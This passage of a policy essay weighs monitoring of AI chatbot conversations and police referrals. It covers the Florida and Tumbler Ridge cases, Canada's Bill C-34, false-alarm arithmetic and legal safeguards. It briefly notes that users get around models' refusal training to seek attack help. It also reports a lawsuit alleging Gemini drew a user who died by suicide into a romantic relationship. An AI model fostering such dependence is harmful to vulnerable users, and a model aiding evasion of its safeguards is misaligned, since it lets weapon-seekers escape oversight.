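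The usual objection is that typing is conduct, because a person who sends words to a company's server does something others can observe, when they could have kept the words to themselves. This is a strong objection to treating a chat as pure thought. It is a weaker objection to intellectual privacy, because reading a book and talking to a friend are also conduct, and people have good reason to want privacy for both.

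Suppose the same person produces the sentence "I want to hurt my boss" in a paper diary, in a diary kept with an AI, and in text that a computer decodes from a brain implant.

Writing in a diary is conduct, but the writer communicates with nobody. American police can still seize a diary with a warrant, and prosecutors can use it as evidence. But most people would be appalled if officials photographed everyone's diary each night and ran the pages through a classifier, which would mean searching millions of people they had no reason to suspect.

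The AI diary contains the same sentence, but a company receives it and a chatbot answers. The writer chose this, which strengthens the objection about conduct, though the choice is often less deliberate than buying stamps and posting a letter. One woman in the reproductive-health study said ChatGPT was the only place that would "proactively ask" for information. The woman arrested in Florida said she used AI like a diary. If she meant her words as a threat and knew that others might read them, they were more than thought. If she believed she was writing only for herself, prosecuting her would come uncomfortably close to punishing her for her thoughts.

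Brain implants are the hardest case for anyone who relies on the difference between thought and conduct. Researchers have built implants that turn attempted speech into text for people who cannot speak. A message that a user deliberately composes this way deserves the same treatment as a typed one, because the implant serves as a keyboard. But suppose a future device also picked up words that the user had only imagined and never meant to send. The user would have done nothing, so no one could object that the monitoring covers conduct rather than thought, and scanning those words for threats would literally be monitoring thought.

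A rule covering everything in an AI conversation could reach words the user did not mean to send if a brain implant passed them to a chatbot, just as it could reach a friend's text messages when an AI assistant reads them. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the rule to words the user meant to send, but the device would then need a reliable way to identify them.

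## The case for monitoring, and limits meant to stop its spread

Critics conclude that companies and legislators should either refuse to monitor AI conversations or strictly limit the monitoring. Without any monitoring, companies could miss warnings of attacks, because some people tell chatbots about attacks they are planning.

### What monitoring could prevent

The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed her hobbies and the places she often went. He wrote that he would wait for her in a gym car park, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received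 eight years' probation.

His lawyer said he owned no guns, so nobody can be sure he would have killed her. But he had named a victim, a deadline, a place and a method, and few people would want OpenAI to keep such messages to itself.

Tumbler Ridge is a weaker argument for referrals because the police already knew a good deal about the shooter. The Logic reports that OpenAI would have told the police about the shooter under its newer protocols. But Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that officers had made several mental-health calls to the shooter's home and had seized firearms there, which the owner later asked to have back. A report from OpenAI might have prompted them to act again, or it might have added little.

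A biological attack could do far more damage than a shooting. De Mello Barreto notes that AI models can supply laboratory protocols, and that researchers have used them to direct laboratory robots. De Mello Barreto's example of a cyberattack is Triton, malware that tried to disable safety systems at petrochemical plants in the Middle East in 2017. Companies train their models to refuse to help with such attacks, but users find ways around the training. A company that monitors conversations can notice when someone succeeds and cut that person off. The person can then go to a competitor, so de Mello Barreto wants a central system to warn other developers.

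Monitoring can also help users without involving the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety group, told The Canadian Press in *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) that rules like those in Bill C-34 would probably have saved many lives, mainly from suicide. This is one advocate's estimate. This kind of monitoring needs only software that recognizes the danger and responds well, so it carries much less of the risk that critics fear.

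### Whether a narrow law now prevents a broad one later

Some people who dislike surveillance might still support a narrow law because they think legislators will otherwise pass a much broader one in haste after a disaster, as happened with the Patriot Act.

Canada's experience is more mixed. In 2021 the government proposed rules that would have required online platforms to monitor content and report quickly to the police. After widespread criticism, it wrote a bill that exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child abuse material. That bill died in 2025. After Tumbler Ridge, some people wanted to revive it and extend it to chatbots. Geist argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that this would have removed both protections. BetaKit reported that the justice minister threatened to legislate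 unless OpenAI changed its approach. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259*, Geist (2026) called those ten days one of the fastest-moving technology policy debates in recent memory.

The killings created pressure for a broad law, but Canada has not passed one. Bill C-34, introduced four months after the killings, excluded private messaging and did not require companies to call the police.

A narrow law could reduce that pressure. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) argues that if Canada had already had a regulator for chatbots, ministers would have known OpenAI's criteria without summoning its executives to Ottawa. But legislators can later expand a narrow law, as they did with the Bank Secrecy Act after September 2001.

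An example with invented numbers shows when the theory would hold. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major attack involving AI in the next ten years. Suppose also that, without a narrow law, legislators would respond to an attack with a broad search duty 30% of the time, and would never pass one without an attack. The chance of a broad duty is then 15%. If a narrow law reduced the chance of that response from 30% to 20%, the chance of a broad duty following an attack would fall to 10%. But the narrow law might also grow into a broad one without any attack. If that adds more than 5 percentage points, the narrow law makes a broad one more likely overall. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the theory is a reason to write a narrow law carefully, but a weak reason to pass one that has little other benefit.

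### Two proposals for a narrow duty

De Mello Barreto suggests that companies could have a duty to report attempted misuse, as they do under American law for child sexual abuse material. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would similarly have made AI developers report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But a company that only has to report misuse may choose not to look for it.

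The alternative is to make companies keep certain records, as the Bank Secrecy Act does. When the Supreme Court upheld that Act in 1974, it relied partly on the facts that the government needed legal process to see the records and that the rules covered specific kinds of transactions. An AI law could follow the same pattern. Because chats reveal more than payments do, de Mello Barreto suggests further limits:

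- Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon.
- Companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk.
- They would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could not use it for any purpose except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of something else.
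- Independent boards would watch for expansion, and users could sue over improper access or sharing.

De Mello Barreto presents these as possibilities and concedes that some may be unnecessary. The proposal fits the best reason for treating chatbots differently from email, since it targets dangerous help that the company's own system would provide. Its legal weakness is the scanning, because if the law required it, companies would be searching on the government's orders, and the Ninth Circuit distinguished such searches from mere reporting.

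Lior also covers threats and would let courts develop the duty case by case. A company might meet it by restricting an account, contacting someone the user had designated or, in extreme cases, alerting the authorities. Lior argues that the duty is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because AI users have less confidentiality to lose. Critics should worry about that argument, because it makes today's poor privacy protection a reason to allow more disclosure. The same reasoning could apply to any online service with a permissive privacy policy.

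The short version of the proposal in Fortune (2026) would impose the duty only after software had flagged a user's behaviour and people had reviewed it. This keeps the duty narrow but gives companies a reason to review less. Lior discusses a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. If no employee looked at those flags, the Fortune version might not have required Google to do anything. A better rule would also require companies to review the most serious flags within a set time.

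### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

Lior expects many false positives, because AI companies have so many users and violent talk is so common online. The following assumptions are invented, apart from the number of users, but they show how serious the problem could be:

- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users.
- Over three months, 120 of them are planning real attacks and reveal this in their chats.
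- The software flags 90% of those 120.
- It also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users.

The software then flags 108 attackers and about 120,000 harmless people. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the software correctly ignores 99.99% of harmless users. If OpenAI sent all these names to the police, the police would have little hope of finding the 108 attackers.

Human review can improve this enormously, but the result depends on how often reviewers pass on a false alarm.

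| Who decides | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 108 | 120,000 | 0.09% |
| Careful reviewers, who pass on 90% of attackers and 0.1% of false alarms | 97 | 120 | 45% |
| Less careful reviewers, who pass on 90% and 1% | 97 | 1,200 | 7% |
| Nervous reviewers, who pass on 97% and 5% | 105 | 6,000 | 2% |

The nervous reviewers catch eight more attackers than the careful ones, at the price of sending the police to almost 6,000 more harmless people.

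Review is cheap. If each flag takes 20 minutes, 120,000 flags take 40,000 hours, or about 80 people working full time for the three months. At $50 an hour, this costs $2 million. The loss of privacy is a greater harm, since even the careful reviewers read the private conversations of 120,000 harmless people. They also dismiss 11 attackers whom the software had flagged. The software missed another 12, so 23 of the 120 attackers go undetected.

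Reviewers may not be this careful. Diab notes that people use chatbots for help with crime novels, for role-play or to vent, and that AI companies rarely know a user's psychiatric history, criminal record or access to weapons. Even clinicians who know these things struggle to predict violence. Lior adds that human oversight of other technologies has proved fragile over time. A reviewer who dismisses a thousand false alarms for each real one may well stop reading closely.

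OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), far more than the few cases that reached the news. That number is close to the careful reviewers' total of 217, but this does not mean 45% of OpenAI's referrals were right. If only 12 users were planning attacks, the same reviewers would refer about 130 people, and only ten of them would be dangerous. The public would need to know what the police found to judge how many of OpenAI's referrals were right.

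### How penalties could lead to over-reporting

A company that has flagged a user can make two mistakes: keeping quiet about someone dangerous or reporting someone harmless. Suppose the first mistake costs the company *L* in damages and fines, the second costs it *c*, and the user has a probability *p* of being dangerous. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and reporting has one of (1 − *p*) × *c*. A company that cares only about money will therefore report the user whenever

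*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a missed attack costs $10 million and a wrongful report costs $1,000, the company should report anyone with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous. In the example above, every flagged user has about a one-in-1,100 chance, so the company would do best to skip the review and report all 120,000. If a wrongful report cost $100,000, the threshold would rise to about 1%.

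Diab makes the same objection to a reporting duty, and expects that the police, who already struggle with the volume of digital evidence, would have to sort true reports from false ones. In a later report on Bill C-34, Hannaford (2026) predicts that heavy fines and unclear obligations will lead AI companies to "retain more, monitor more, disclose more". This worry is reasonable for the bill's duty to interrupt dangerous chats, but less convincing for referrals, because the bill would not punish a company simply for not calling the police.

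Lawsuits already create this pressure. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that 30 new suits concern Tumbler Ridge. Without a legal duty to report, these incentives would remain, whereas a well-designed law could improve them. De Mello Barreto's proposal to let users sue would make wrongful reports more expensive for companies. A law could also protect a company that followed a published procedure, whether or not it reported the user. Legislators should be wary of copying therapists' immunity for good-faith warnings, which protects those who speak up but also leaves little penalty for a wrongful report.

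Geist would start with transparency instead of a reporting duty, requiring companies to disclose their standards for contacting the police and to publish yearly totals. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Geist thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether its process was sound and whether it followed it, not by what everyone learned after the killings. Owen and Hayes also oppose a law that starts with reporting, since a report comes only when harm is already close. They would go further and have a regulator require risk assessments and enforce safety standards.

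Transparency adds much less risk than a reporting duty, because it gives companies no new reason to send chats to the police. It also does less for a potential victim if a company publishes poor standards and follows them. Publishing referral totals might still create some pressure to refer more chats, since a company with few referrals could look careless after the next attack.

Diab also discusses an agency of trained threat assessors that would receive companies' reports and decide which ones to give the police. This could spare many harmless people a police visit, but companies would still scan everyone's chats, and the agency would still lack context. Diab prefers voluntary standards that governments negotiate with each company. OpenAI has promised to set up a direct line to Canada's national police and review past cases again. Voluntary agreements avoid the penalties that encourage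 over-reporting, but critics have good reason to distrust them because officials and companies can change them without a vote.

### Limits on what companies look for and how the police use it

A closed list of harms would stop officials from adding new purposes a little at a time, but such lists seldom stay the same. Congress has repeatedly lengthened the list of crimes that justify a wiretap, and in 2024 it added enticement and trafficking to what online companies must report. Still, each addition needed a vote, and the growth took decades. Lists that ministers can extend are much weaker. In Britain, councils gained access to communications data without a new Act. Bill C-34's rules on chatbot behaviour include a clause of this kind, which, as Hannaford points out, covers "any other type of behaviour specified in the regulations". If legislators want a list to stay closed, they should require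 a vote of the legislature for each addition.

Even if the list stays closed, the police may want to reuse what companies collect, because existing records are easy to search. A ban on other uses could prevent this, but such limits have a poor record with large databases. The reports that banks file, for example, now serve 464 agencies. A more hopeful example is the US federal law on addiction-treatment records, which bars prosecutors from using them against a patient without the patient's consent or a court order. Cheon and colleagues suggest a similar rule for referred chats. A court would have to approve before the state could punish a user for the conversation itself, and it could consider whether the user had done anything besides write. Evidence of other crimes would follow the ordinary rules.

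De Mello Barreto's ban is stricter, and probably too strict to last. If the police were looking for a bomb-maker and found that someone was abusing a child, they could not act on it. A single case like that would probably lead legislators to repeal the ban. The rule Cheon and colleagues propose is easier to defend because it would let the police protect the child.

Warrants block general searches by making the police justify their suspicion of a particular person. They have one of the best records of any limit, because American police have needed a judge's approval for each wiretap since 1968. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the police need a warrant to get a subscriber's identity from an internet provider, even if the provider is willing to hand it over, though Bill C-22 would lower the standard of suspicion. But a warrant requirement only restrains the police when they ask for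 a chat, and in a referral the company sends it unasked. Cheon and colleagues would let the company volunteer only relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify the user, and would make the police use legal process to get anything more. Under that rule, deputies might still have visited the woman in Florida, but without receiving her whole chat history.

### Deletion and expiry dates

Old records make it easy to search for something that nobody was looking for when the company collected them. Deletion dates prevent this only if nobody can suspend them. In 2025, a court in a copyright case made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, so a company's policy of deleting data is clearly not enough. De Mello Barreto would let companies keep data past its deletion date only under a warrant, which would rule out such an order in a civil suit. Albuquerque's 14-day limit on licence-plate data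 shows that limits of this kind can work.

An expiry clause makes a power harder to keep, because supporters have to win another vote to renew it. Such a clause helped to end the American phone-records programme, which had found little, but has done less to restrain Section 702, which the government considers essential. Monitoring AI conversations will probably produce some dramatic arrests, so legislators are likely to renew it. Critics could still use each renewal to demand better safeguards, as Congress has done with Section 702. The expiry of a legal duty is unlikely to end monitoring that companies also do by choice, since scanning continued in Europe even after the legal exception for it lapsed.

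### Counts, audits and notice

Published counts make small changes visible. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company received 146 government requests for content and 620 for other data in the first half of 2026. It had reported 75 and 224 for the previous six months. Content requests nearly doubled and the others almost tripled, which the few cases in the news would not have shown.

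Those figures leave out referrals. OpenAI made at least 200 from July to September, more than the number of government requests for content it received in the previous six months. By this measure, the company's own monitoring now seems to be a larger source of police leads than official requests for content. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report would be most useful if it gave the numbers of flags, human reviews and referrals, and how many referrals turned out to be false alarms. OpenAI also sent 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, though it has explained that several reports can concern the same user.

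Counting alone does not stop monitoring from growing. The US Treasury publishes the number of suspicious-activity reports, and that number has grown enormously. Someone also has to be able to object to the figures.

That could be an outside auditor with access to cases that a company or government would not publish. An auditor can stop officials from quietly stretching a rule's wording, but only if it is willing to disagree with them. The secret court that supervised American phone surveillance accepted the government's broad reading of section 215. An independent board rejected that reading, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed the surveillance to the public. An auditor of AI monitoring should therefore publish its findings, and should not be the agency that gets blamed for missed attacks. Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission might face such blame, which would give it more reason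 to question companies for reporting too few people than for reporting too many.

Telling users that they have been reported lets them complain. Jenny Paton could take Poole council to a tribunal only because she knew that its officials had followed her family. Customers reported by their bank get no such chance. The American Wiretap Act requires notice to the people named in an order, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though a judge can postpone it. AI companies could likewise tell users about a referral once the danger has passed. Some harmless users would be frightened and might say less to chatbots afterwards, but they could correct a mistake that might otherwise stay in police files.

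### Conversations the provider cannot read

If a company cannot read people's conversations with an AI, it cannot hand them over, reuse them or be forced to scan them. It could keep itself from reading them by letting people run a model on their own devices, or by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Either design would block more routes to wider monitoring than any legal limit would, because most of those routes start with the company's access to the conversations.

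This limit has held fairly well in messaging, even during Europe's long dispute over scanning. But governments keep looking for ways around encryption, especially scanning on the user's device.

The design also gives up the benefits of monitoring. OpenAI could not have warned the FBI about the man in Florida if it had been unable to read his messages, and a company could not notice someone using its model to design a pathogen. The second loss is more serious, because a chatbot can provide expert help that a private message to a friend does not. Companies could reduce this loss by offering unreadable conversations only with models too weak to give such help, and keeping their most capable models on services they can monitor. People could then confide in a chatbot about their health, marriage or anger at their boss without a company being able to read it. Companies would have to keep checking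 which models are weak enough, since next year's small models may be much more capable.
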